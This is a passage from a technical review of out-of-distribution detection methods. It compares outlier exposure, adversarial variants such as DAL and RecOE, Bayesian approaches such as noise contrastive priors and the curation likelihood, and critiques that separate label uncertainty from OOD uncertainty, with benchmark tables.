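- starts a perturbation p for each outlier at a tiny random value
- takes ten gradient steps that increase the outlier loss minus γ times the size of p, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries
- raises γ if the average size of the perturbations exceeds ρ, and lowers γ if it is below ρ
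- updates the network to reduce the loss on the perturbed features, together with the ordinary loss on in-distribution data.

DAL's behaviour depends on the step size and number of steps in its approximate search, as well as on ρ. If the features feed into a single linear layer, as is usual, and can take any value, the outlier loss is a convex function of the features. The exact worst case is then the ordinary outlier loss plus ρ times the steepest slope that the loss can reach. An exact adversary would send a vanishing share of the outliers ever farther away, where the network becomes ever more confident, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Training would amount to ordinary exposure with a penalty on the last layer's weights. DAL stops its search after ten steps, which keeps the perturbed outliers at a finite distance.

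### What the bound guarantees

Wang, Fang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained model ŵ satisfies

R(ŵ) ≤ min_w R(w; ρ) + αL · max{W(real, auxiliary) − ρ, 0} + ε

Here R(ŵ) is the model's in-distribution loss plus α times its outlier loss on the OOD data it will meet, where α is the λ of the earlier formulas. R(w; ρ) is the same sum, but with the outlier loss replaced by the worst loss in the ball. W(real, auxiliary) is the Wasserstein distance between the future OOD data and the source of the training outliers. The last term, ε, is a sampling error that shrinks as the training sets grow.

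The ball contains a distribution within a distance max{W − ρ, 0} of the real OOD data. The model's loss on that distribution can't exceed the worst loss in the ball, and moving from there to the real OOD data adds at most L to the loss per unit of distance.

Increasing ρ shrinks the distance term in the bound. If αL is 0.1 and the real OOD data are 12 units away, the term is 1.2 for ordinary exposure, 0.2 for ρ = 10 and zero for any ρ of at least 12. But a larger ball gives the adversary more options, so the best achievable worst-case loss, min_w R(w; ρ), rises with ρ. Once ρ reaches 12, the distance term can't shrink further, so increasing ρ only makes the bound worse.

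Below that point, each unit of ρ raises the worst-case loss by at most αL and lowers the distance term by exactly αL. Apart from sampling error, the bound is therefore never worse than the one for ordinary exposure. It is better only to the extent that training keeps the worst-case loss from rising by the full amount.

Nobody can calculate the bound, because W(real, auxiliary) depends on OOD data that the model has not yet been exposed to. Wang, Fang and colleagues chose ρ from five values between 0.01 and 100, using validation data held out from the in-distribution data and the training outliers. They could use this data to check whether training still works at a given ρ, but not to estimate how far a new kind of outlier will be from the training outliers. In one of their tests, which used large search steps, training failed at ρ = 100 but not at ρ = 0.5.

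The constant L is also a concern because it can be extremely large when distance is measured in pixels. In attacks on models trained with ordinary exposure, changing each pixel by one brightness level could turn uncertain predictions into confident ones. DAL measures distance between features instead, but those features change throughout training, and the theorem assumes a fixed distance on the inputs.

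Chen and colleagues' earlier bound for ALOE has a similar gap. Under it, a detector's error on future data is at most the sum of its training error, the error of the best possible detector, and half of a divergence between the training outliers and the future ones. The divergence measures how differently competing detectors would rank on the two sets of outliers. It depends on unseen data, and the bound has no ρ to reduce it.

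### Results for DAL in 2023

Wang, Fang and colleagues compared the methods on the same network, with Tiny Images as the outlier source. The table shows average FPR95 over five test sets, followed by results on a harder test where a CIFAR-10 classifier has to detect CIFAR-100 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exposure | 4.7 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
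| DOE | 4.0 | 41.0 | 29.8 |
| ATOM | 2.8 | 37.8 | not tested |
| POEM | 2.8 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| DAL | 2.7 | 29.7 | 25.5 |

The best methods have nearly the same averages on CIFAR-10. DAL leads POEM by about 0.1 points, while Ming and colleagues found that POEM's result had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between training runs. DAL's lead is clearer on CIFAR-100, but its improvement over ordinary exposure varies widely between test sets. DAL reduced FPR95 from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers and from 48.0% to 26.1% on iSUN, a set of natural scenes. On LSUN, another set of scenes, it made almost no difference (16.3% and 16.1%).

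In the harder test, POEM did worse than ordinary exposure, and DOE did no better. DAL lowered FPR95 by four points, which Wang, Fang and colleagues attribute to training on perturbed outliers close to the in-distribution data. DAL's AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary exposure, so the improvement is specific to the region around the threshold.

DOE's results also show how much these comparisons depend on the outlier source. On CIFAR-100, DOE improved on ordinary exposure by 20 points in its original paper, which used Tiny ImageNet as the source, but by two points with Tiny Images and the same network architecture.

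### Comparisons up to November 2026

Recent tests by Shen and colleagues are less favourable to the adversarial approach. They include POEM and DivOE (a 2023 method that adds adversarial perturbations to real outliers), but not DOE or DAL. The last row is Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, which has no adversary and learns separate feature directions for in-distribution images and outliers.

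| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exposure | 13.8 | 61.9 |
| POEM | 17.8 | 67.8 |
| DivOE | 11.7 | 60.1 |
| RecOE | 4.4 | 36.3 |

POEM did worse than ordinary exposure on both datasets, whereas in Ming and colleagues' experiments it was far ahead on CIFAR-10. Its loss function may partly explain this, because the same loss with randomly chosen outliers did about equally badly (18.2% and 66.9%). DivOE's perturbations improved on ordinary exposure by about two points. On CIFAR-10 the improvement came entirely from the texture images, where FPR95 fell from 21.8% to 12.3%. On the Places365 scenes, the hardest of the five test sets, FPR95 stayed at 45%.

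RecOE reduced FPR95 on those scenes to 8.3%. It uses two sets of directions, one for in-distribution images and one for outliers. An image's reconstruction error under either set is ‖z − UUᵀz‖², where z is the image's feature vector after scaling and centring, and the columns of U are the directions in that set. Training reduces each image's error under its own group's set and penalises its error under the other group's set if that error falls below a fixed margin.

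Removing the penalty that separates the groups raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%. The outlier directions matter less. On ImageNet-1K, a version that learned only the in-distribution directions had an FPR95 of 38.2%, compared with 36.3% for the full method. Most of the improvement over ordinary exposure therefore seems to come from describing the in-distribution data better.

DOE's original results can be roughly compared with RecOE's because both used the same outlier sources and network architectures. On CIFAR-10, where four of the five test sets were the same, DOE's FPR95 of 5.2% is close to RecOE's 4.4%. On ImageNet-1K, where the test sets were identical, DOE's 59.8% is far worse than RecOE's 36.3%. However, the training details must have differed, since the two papers' figures for ordinary exposure on ImageNet-1K are 12 points apart. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that RecOE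 has no guarantee for unseen OOD distributions. DAL has one, but it depends on a distance that nobody can measure in advance.

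## The case for building outliers into a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model's weight posterior covers every weight setting that fits the training data. In practice, these settings often agree too much about unfamiliar inputs, although in theory they should disagree enough to make outliers unnecessary. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) found that a simple Bayesian network detected OOD images about as badly as an ordinary network, and far worse than one trained with outlier exposure. They attribute this to the lack of training outliers rather than to the Bayesian approach.

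Adding outliers to a Bayesian model is not straightforward, however. In logarithms, Bayes' rule reads

log p(w | D) = log p(w) + Σ log p(y | x, w) + constant

Here log p(w) is the log prior over the weights, and each log p(y | x, w) is the log-probability of an observed label. The outlier loss rewards flat predictions on inputs with no observed label, so adding it to the sum is not the same as conditioning on evidence. Wang and Aitchison conclude that a Bayesian neural network cannot be conditioned on outliers with the usual loss. Researchers have responded by putting outliers into the prior, writing a likelihood for them, or changing the approximate inference.

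### Noise around the training data

A prior on weights is a poor way to express a belief such as "be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs", because no single weight has a clear meaning. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, express the belief through inputs and outputs instead. They add Gaussian noise to each training input x to get a new input x̃, and ask for a wide output distribution there. For a regression model with a single weight setting, the loss is

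−E_in[log p(y|x)] + γ E_x̃[KL(p_prior(y|x̃) ‖ p_model(y|x̃))]

This is outlier exposure for regression, with a wide normal distribution as the target and γ in place of λ. In the Bayesian version, the second term applies to the model's predicted mean, which varies with the weights. The loss therefore increases the epistemic uncertainty at x̃, while a separate output estimates the label noise.

The direction of the divergence penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the model's distribution has the right centre, the penalty is 47.2 when it is ten times too narrow but only 1.8 when it is ten times too wide. Standard variational inference, which approximates the posterior by minimising a KL divergence, uses the opposite direction and would swap these two numbers. Hafner and colleagues nevertheless saw little difference between the two directions in preliminary experiments.

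A test of the noise contrastive prior used flight delays. The model started with 10 labelled flights and repeatedly chose 10 more whose delays were predicted to be most informative. The prior clearly improved predictions on later flights. When the model trained on all 700,000 flights, the prior left the likelihood unchanged and slightly raised the typical error, from 24.59 to 24.71 minutes. The benefit may have disappeared because priors tend to matter less as data accumulate, but the later flights also differed only subtly from the training data.

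### Whether uncertainty spreads from the boundary

Hafner and colleagues enforce uncertainty only near the boundary of the training data and hypothesize that it will spread to everything beyond. Their one-dimensional regression example supports this, as do Lee and colleagues' results on points in a plane. But Vernekar and colleagues' classifier stayed confident far from the data even when outliers covered the whole boundary.

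Images are a harder test, which Hafner and colleagues left to future work. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value moves the image about 55σ in total, but only about σ along any one direction, such as the direction that would make a dog look more like a cat. The noisy image is therefore far from the original but still shows the same dog. A network trained with such images as outliers can learn to recognise the noise itself, as happened when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it.

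Other kinds of noise can work better. Kristiadi and colleagues made outliers by shuffling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and rescaling its contrast. For a non-Bayesian CIFAR-10 classifier, these outliers reduced average FPR95 from 52.4% to 31.0%, while photographs from ImageNet reduced it to 22.8%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 81.0% to 60.1% with noise and to 54.0% with photographs. These results are weak support for the boundary hypothesis, since blurred noise is not close to photographs of animals. The test sets also included synthetic noise, which may account for part of the gain.

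A more careful way to find the boundary is to estimate where data are sparse. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, fit a density model to the training inputs, then start from points in the data and move step by step towards lower density. The resulting "pseudo-inputs" lie in sparse regions next to the data. In a toy regression problem, they were enough to give the model the desired uncertainty farther out as well.

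Segonne and colleagues also avoid inventing labels. For each input x, their model infers a Gamma distribution q(λ|x) over the label's precision λ, which is one divided by its variance. (This λ is not the weight of the outlier loss.) Neural networks compute the distribution's two parameters. On a pseudo-input x̂, the loss contains only KL(q(λ|x̂) ‖ p(λ)), where p(λ) is a fixed prior. An input without a label provides no evidence about its own precision, so its posterior should equal the prior, and the KL penalty pushes the model towards that.

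They criticise noise contrastive priors for making the model's main predictions worse. Their evidence is a comparison of nine methods on 24 regression datasets, some with the middle third of the observations held out. A Bayesian network without outliers had the lowest prediction error on eight datasets, and noise contrastive priors on none. Segonne and colleagues protect their model's predictions by training the mean first and using pseudo-inputs only to train the variance.

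Their method gave the best likelihood on only two datasets, while the same model without pseudo-inputs did so on five. They accept this in exchange for more cautious uncertainty. The method also needs a reasonable density estimate, which is hard to get for images, so they place the pseudo-inputs in the low-dimensional internal space of an image generator, where the density is easier to estimate.

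### Priors over functions

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, work with distributions over functions. A distribution over weights implies a distribution over the functions that the network computes. Let q be the approximate posterior, p the prior, and f(X) the network's outputs on a finite set of inputs X. The KL divergence between the two distributions over functions equals the largest divergence between their outputs on any such set. Inference then becomes

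min_q { −E_q[log p(y_D | f(X_D))] + sup_X KL(q_f(X) ‖ p_f(X)) }

where X_D and y_D are the training inputs and labels, and "sup" is a maximum that the search may only approach.

This is also a minimax problem, in which the adversary looks for the inputs where the model's distribution q has moved farthest from the prior. In outlier exposure, an unrestricted adversary copies the in-distribution data and ruins the classifier's confidence. An unrestricted adversary does no harm here, because adding an input to X never lowers the divergence, so the adversary can include every input rather than favor one region. If q can be any distribution, the solution is the exact posterior.

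Nobody can search over every set of inputs, so at each training step Rudner and colleagues draw a few sets of "context points" from a distribution they choose and use the set with the largest divergence. They call this estimate crude. To calculate the divergence, they approximate the network as a linear function of its weights, which makes its outputs Gaussian. Outliers enter through the context distribution, which determines where the approximate posterior has to stay close to the prior.

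They compared two kinds of context points, random single-colour images and images from a real dataset. The real dataset was KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) for a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows AUROC. "Weight-space Bayes" is variational inference with an ordinary prior on the weights and no context points.

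| Training data and OOD test set | Ordinary network | Weight-space Bayes | Single-colour context | Real-image context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, digits (MNIST) | 87.0 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, letters (NotMNIST) | 74.9 | 88.9 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | 94.7 | 92.1 | 94.8 | 98.1 |

Single-colour images were useful context for small grey pictures of clothing, but on CIFAR-10 a model trained with them did no better than an ordinary network. Real images helped in every case, although using handwritten Japanese characters as context favours the method when the test set is handwritten digits, because the two look similar. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ordinary networks reached 98.0% without outliers. Adding context images did not reduce accuracy, which was 93.6% with CIFAR-100 as context and 93.2% for the ordinary network.

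### A likelihood from data curation

*Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) derives a likelihood from the way people build datasets. The creators of CIFAR-10 told labellers that including a doubtful image was worse than excluding a good one. The creators of ImageNet kept an image only if several people agreed on its class. An image that belongs to no class would fail such a test.

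In the model, S labellers see the same input x, and each independently picks class y with probability p_y(x), which is the network's class posterior. If all of them agree, the image enters the dataset with that label. Otherwise the creators drop it, and its label is "None". The probability that all S labellers pick class y is p_y(x) multiplied by itself S times, so

P(y | x) = p_y(x)^S

P(None | x) = 1 − Σ_y p_y(x)^S

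With three labellers and ten classes, uniform predictions give each class a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001 of a unanimous vote, so P(None) is 0.99. If one class has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the labellers agree on that class with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and P(None) is about 0.27. P(None) is zero when the model is certain and highest when predictions are uniform. Training on outliers labelled "None" therefore flattens the predictions, as the uniform target does, but the loss is now the log-probability of an event.

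The two losses still differ. Wang and Aitchison set S to 10 in their experiments, so a prediction split evenly between two classes gives "None" a probability of 0.998, and the likelihood is close to its maximum. The loss with the uniform target would be infinite, because the other eight classes have probability zero. A larger S also requires more confidence on in-distribution data, since a class probability of 0.9 gives only a 35% chance that ten labellers agree. Wang and Aitchison add a learned constant to the log-odds of "None" so that the proportion of outliers in training does not distort the result.

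"None" labels raise aleatoric uncertainty because all the labellers share the same weights. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and three equally probable weight settings. For a given image, one setting gives cat a probability of 100%, one gives dog 100%, and one gives each 50%. The average prediction is 50/50, and two-thirds of the uncertainty is epistemic. Under either of the first two settings, the labellers would always agree. A "None" label means they disagreed, so it rules out both and leaves only the third. The average prediction is still 50/50, but all of the uncertainty is now aleatoric.

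Wang and Aitchison think this is the right outcome. Someone asked to label a radio as a cat or a dog can only guess, because the question has no correct answer, however much they know about the radio. Wang and Aitchison restrict the argument to OOD inputs without a well-defined label. This excludes a digit in an unusual style, which is also OOD but has a correct label that labellers would agree on.

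The experiments used a Markov chain Monte Carlo method to sample weights, and the score for each input was the entropy of the averaged prediction. The outliers came from a small-image version of ImageNet. The table shows FPR95, the percentage of in-distribution images wrongly flagged, on the two test sets of real images.

| In-distribution data | OOD test set | Bayesian, no outliers | Ordinary exposure | Bayesian, curation likelihood |
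|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 37.6 | 52.2 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.6 | 19.4 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 69.7 | 76.7 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 52.2 | 63.7 | 42.7 |

The combination did best in every test, and it separated three kinds of computer-generated noise and shapes almost perfectly. But the comparison changes both the loss and the type of model, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In the first version of the paper, Wang and Aitchison reported that the likelihood alone also improved ordinary networks. The exposure baseline is also surprisingly weak, since on CIFAR-100 it did worse than a Bayesian network that had seen no outliers.

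The curation explanation only loosely fits the training outliers. Nobody kept the images that the creators of CIFAR rejected, so ImageNet is used instead. Its images also passed a curation process, and many show dogs or trucks, so labellers choosing among the CIFAR-10 classes would agree on their labels.

### Comparing ways to condition on outliers

Kristiadi and colleagues tested four likelihoods in otherwise identical Bayesian networks:

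- *None class*: the network gets one extra output, and every outlier has that class as its label.
- *Soft labels*: every label is a vector of probabilities, which is uniform for outliers. The likelihood is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such vectors.
- *Mixed labels*: in-distribution data keep ordinary labels, and only outliers have soft ones.
- *Exposure likelihood*: every outlier appears K times in the dataset, once with each of the K labels.

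The exposure likelihood expresses the usual outlier loss as a likelihood. The log-probability of seeing every label once is Σ_k log f_k(x), which equals −K·H(U; f(x)). This describes K labellers who each pick a different class, which would be strange to observe. Even if predictions are uniform over ten classes, ten labellers would all pick different classes only 0.04% of the time. Kristiadi and colleagues regard this likelihood as a heuristic and the none class as the cleanest of the four.

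For inference, they mainly used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the weight posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The outliers were again small ImageNet images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on in-distribution data, in percentage points. The FPR95 figures are averages over six OOD test sets.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 |
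|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4 | 81.0 | 14.3 |
| Laplace, no outliers | 53.6 | 81.3 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary exposure | 22.8 | 54.0 | 15.0 |
| Laplace, exposure likelihood | 23.3 | 53.9 | 4.4 |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 21.8 | 52.5 | 4.4 |
| Laplace, soft labels | 38.5 | 60.9 | 7.1 |
| Laplace, none class | 20.1 | 47.4 | 6.1 |

With the same outlier loss, the Laplace approximation made almost no difference to detection (23.3% against 22.8%) but cut calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0 to 4.4 points. At least for this simple approximation, the outliers improved detection and the Bayesian averaging improved calibration.

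More elaborate Bayesian methods needed outliers just as much. With the sampling method that Wang and Aitchison used, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 60.3% without outliers and 25.0% with a none class. An ensemble of ordinary networks improved from 32.3% to 17.0%, the best of these results. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a similar reject class had failed on unfamiliar photographs, but their only outliers were house numbers. A broader source of outliers seems to fix this problem. The soft-label method did worst because the Dirichlet likelihood takes the logarithm of each label probability. Ordinary labels give all but one class a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

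The Bayesian model also limits the overconfidence far from the origin that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, a benefit that average detection rates may not show. Suppose the gap between two classes' logits has mean αm at a distant input, where α is the distance. Uncertainty in the weights gives the gap a standard deviation of αs. As α grows, the probability averaged over the weights tends to the chance that the gap is positive, which depends only on m/s. If m = s, it levels off at 84%. In a two-dimensional example, Kristiadi and colleagues found that ordinary exposure gave sensible uncertainty near the data but high confidence far away, where the Bayesian versions were less confident.

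### Adding penalties to approximate inference

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, adds two penalties directly to the free energy, the objective of variational inference. The free energy is the average training loss under q plus the KL divergence from the prior, and each penalty has its own coefficient. One penalty is the outlier loss on an unlabelled "uncertainty dataset", averaged over q. Huang derives it from a fictitious dataset in which every outlier appears with every label, as in Kristiadi and colleagues' exposure likelihood. With this penalty alone, the best possible q would be the posterior under that likelihood, raised to a power set by the coefficient, so the method is still Bayesian inference, with the coefficient controlling the weight of the invented data.

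The other penalty targets calibration on in-distribution data. Let r be the model's confidence on an example, and let c be 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The penalty sums (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) over pairs of training examples, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidence, and takes the square root. At 90% confidence, two wrong predictions contribute 0.81 before weighting, while one right and one wrong contribute −0.09. Because the penalty depends on pairs, it can't be the log-likelihood of independent labels, so the result no longer approximates any ordinary posterior. On CIFAR-100, the penalty cut calibration error by half for a Bayesian network and by more than 20% for an ordinary one.

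The two penalties can conflict, because lowering confidence on outliers may make the model too cautious on in-distribution data. To address this, Huang adds a separate network that rejects inputs where it predicts a gap between confidence and accuracy. The full method gave the best results on both in-distribution and OOD data, but only when it could reject some inputs. Huang defines the uncertainty dataset as a sample from the OOD distribution and uses Tiny ImageNet for OOD images, so the experiments don't test the method on outliers from a different distribution.

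### Which uncertainty should change

These methods produce different beliefs about an outlier. Noise contrastive priors raise epistemic uncertainty, and function-space priors keep it close to its prior level. The curation likelihood raises aleatoric uncertainty, and conditioning on more outliers increases the model's confidence that their labels are random. A "none" class may produce neither kind of uncertainty, because the model can assign high probability to the input belonging to no known class.

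Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the problems being studied. Hafner and colleagues predict flight delays, and even a very unusual flight has a delay that someone could look up. The model's uncertainty about that flight is therefore best described as missing knowledge, and their method of choosing new labels depends on this description. If the model treated unusual flights as noisy instead, the method would give them low priority for labelling. Wang and Aitchison's radio has no correct label among cats and dogs, so collecting more labels would not help. For classifiers, the label "None" therefore suits semantic shift but not covariate shift.

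For detection alone, the choice may not matter much, because Wang and Aitchison score inputs by total uncertainty, which rises in either case. The choice matters more when a system has to decide whether to collect more data or hand the input to a person.

### Whether a prior can depend on outliers

Kristiadi and colleagues chose likelihoods partly because they consider a prior built from outliers "controversial". It would also make the KL term in variational inference hard to compute. Mathematically, though, the boundary between prior and likelihood is a matter of bookkeeping. If O stands for the outliers and their assumed labels, then

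p(w | D, O) ∝ p(D | w) · p(O | w) · p(w)

We can treat p(O | w) as a likelihood, or combine it with p(w) to form a prior that already accounts for the outliers. Both give the same posterior over the weights.

A more serious concern is that the outliers may depend on the training labels. This happens with noise contrastive priors, because Hafner and colleagues centre the wide output distribution at each noisy input on the label of the original example. Each label then counts once as data and again, more weakly, as part of the prior. A broad set of photographs chosen in advance avoids this double counting. Using the training inputs is less of a problem, since the model predicts labels and takes the inputs as given.

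An outlier adversary uses the current model to choose inputs, which does not in itself violate Bayes' rule. Hafner and colleagues' model also selects the flights it learns from, but it then receives their true delays. The adversary's outliers all get the label "None", whatever they show. If the search returns a recognisable dog, the model conditions on a false observation, and applying Bayes' rule correctly will make it less certain about dogs.

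## The case that exposure trains the wrong quantity

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which known class is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class. They argue that detectors do not properly separate the two, and that outlier exposure has the same problem because it trains the model to use label uncertainty as a substitute for OOD uncertainty.

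Most of Li and colleagues' argument concerns ordinary classifiers. Detectors based on class probabilities measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, while those based on the network's internal features measure whether those features are far from the ones seen in training. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. In one experiment, they trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on the trucks, so no threshold on confidence could separate dogs from trucks.

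Outlier exposure adds training examples from outside the known classes but no new output for them, so the model can indicate that an input belongs to none of the classes only by giving every class equal probability.

### Uncertain familiar images and confident mistakes

Many photographs in ImageNet-1K show several objects, any of which could be the correct label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K. They tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, plus a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. All five were less certain about the multi-label images than about other in-distribution images. The AUROC for telling multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

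The networks also often make the opposite mistake and accept OOD images. On pictures of striped textures, the networks were as confident as on in-distribution images, and detection was close to chance. When the threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average across 14 networks and three OOD test sets. The average acceptance rate was over 60% for each of three other scores computed from the logits. The largest network still accepted 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images with the highest class probability and 44.8% with the highest logit.

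Li and colleagues found similar failures in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and at least 83% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia. The caption result is weak evidence, because the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so a confident answer may be correct.

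None of these networks was trained on outliers, so the figures show the problem that exposure is meant to solve. In theory, an exposed model can tell a multi-label image from an outlier. With 1,000 classes, an in-distribution image with two equally good labels should get a confidence of 0.5, while an input that clearly resembles the training outliers should get 0.001. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate when an input only partly resembles the training outliers. An input that is equally likely to be an outlier or an in-distribution image with one clear label should also get a confidence of about 0.5. Li and colleagues didn't run the multi-label test on exposed models, so their experiment can't show how often this happens.

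### Features that the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues next asked how much a classifier's features reveal about OOD inputs. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle beat every ordinary detector they tried, but even with features from the largest network, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect.

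They overstate the result when they call this remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, so a detector with a curved boundary could succeed where it fails. A smaller experiment shows more directly how features can be missing. In a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

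Even when the useful features exist, they are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on in-distribution and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions were specific to each OOD dataset. In one network, the 32 directions computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and of iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, much worse.

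In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap by recording how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. In 19 tests on seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on these records with OOD labels had an AUROC between 87% and 100%. No detector fitted only to in-distribution data closed the gap. Balachandran also found that a faulty benchmark can make a detector's poor result look like a fundamental limit. On one type of document, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than guessing, because the benchmark counted that type as OOD although the network had been trained on it. Removing those documents from the training data raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

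These results can be read as an argument for exposure. The oracle does better than ordinary detectors because it has seen OOD examples, which exposure also supplies. Exposure can also change the network's features, whereas the oracle had to use features learned without outliers. Li and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure was better than an ordinary one at detecting most of their six semantic-shift test sets, but not handwritten digits.

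However, the oracle had a large advantage over exposure, because it was trained and tested on examples from the same dataset. The results on feature directions suggest that outliers from one source could teach a network the wrong features for another. These results are only indirect evidence, because selecting a few fixed directions with one OOD dataset is very different from retraining a whole network on a broad collection.

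### The argument from unlimited data

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that Bayesian methods do not avoid the confusion, even though epistemic uncertainty is meant to represent missing knowledge. As in-distribution data accumulate, the weight posterior concentrates on a single setting. Every weight sample then gives the same predictions, so epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for all inputs. A classifier trained on unlimited images of cats and dogs would therefore have no epistemic uncertainty about an airplane, even though the airplane is OOD, so epistemic uncertainty does not measure whether an input is OOD.

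They illustrate this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. Its features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and only the final linear layer is Bayesian, with a Laplace approximation to the posterior. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection worsened toward that of an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights.

The experiment fits the argument well because its model is simple. With fixed features and one linear layer, the training data eventually determine the predictions everywhere. A more flexible model can remain uncertain away from its data. In the extreme case, if a model stored separate class probabilities for every possible input, training on cats and dogs would leave its beliefs about airplanes at the prior. Neural networks lie between these extremes. Epistemic uncertainty therefore need not vanish on OOD inputs, but what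 remains depends on the prior and the architecture, which may have little to do with whether an input is OOD.

The argument doesn't apply to outlier exposure, because the uncertainty that it trains counts as aleatoric and does not vanish with more data.

Later work mostly agrees that epistemic uncertainty and OOD detection are different things. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10 images that each had about 50 human labels. It used the labels to estimate regret, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. Standard epistemic measures estimate this quantity. The ranking of methods by how well they identified regret had almost no correlation with their ranking by OOD detection (0.18 for near OOD data and 0.04 for far, where 1 means identical rankings). The near and far OOD rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. On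 a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, however, the correlations between the regret and OOD rankings were moderate, at 0.64 and 0.47.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites Li and colleagues' criticism but still uses OOD detection as a test. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, mutual information, the standard entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, did best of the three epistemic measures compared. This result does not answer the criticism, because the comparison included only epistemic measures.

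Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, extend the criticism to ensembles. They point out that the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of M networks can't exceed log M, because it measures how much a label would reveal about which of the M networks produced it. For five networks the limit is 1.61, while total uncertainty over ten classes can reach 2.30. They argue that different degrees of shift can therefore produce similar scores.

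A limit on the size of a score does not in itself prevent good detection, since AUROC depends only on ranking. The probability that an input is OOD, for example, can't exceed 1, yet it is an ideal score. Their experiment is better evidence. They took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. The networks' epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher on the house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 images.

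### When exposure cannot separate the two

The clearest example against exposure itself comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, three years before Li and colleagues' paper. Suppose a classifier has to identify the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. One side has a national design, and the other is the same for every country. Half of the training photographs show the common side, for which the best prediction is 1/K for each of the K countries. The outliers are photographs of poker chips, and their target is also 1/K for each country.

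An ideal exposed classifier gives the same predictions for the coin and the poker chip, even though they are easy to tell apart. Neither more outliers nor perfect knowledge of the OOD data would help, because the training loss treats the two kinds of photograph identically. A classifier with a separate reject class can spread its probability over the countries for the coin and put it all on the reject class for the chip.

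Exposure fails completely here only because the coin is equally likely to come from any country. With many classes, few in-distribution inputs are that ambiguous. The problem is more serious with two classes, where any in-distribution input equally likely to belong to either class gets the same prediction as an outlier.

A reject class therefore avoids the confusion in principle, but it performed about as well as exposure in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used ordinary image benchmarks, in which most images have clear labels, so they would rarely reveal the coin problem.

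### What the detector is for

One reply to Li and colleagues is to redefine the task. Wang and Aitchison count an input as OOD only if it has no well-defined label, which makes label uncertainty the right quantity. A detector should then reject the common side of the coin along with the poker chip. It should also reject ImageNet photographs with two equally good labels, because ten independent labellers would almost never agree on one. This definition suits someone deciding whether to trust a label, but it doesn't help someone check whether a camera has started sending a different kind of image.

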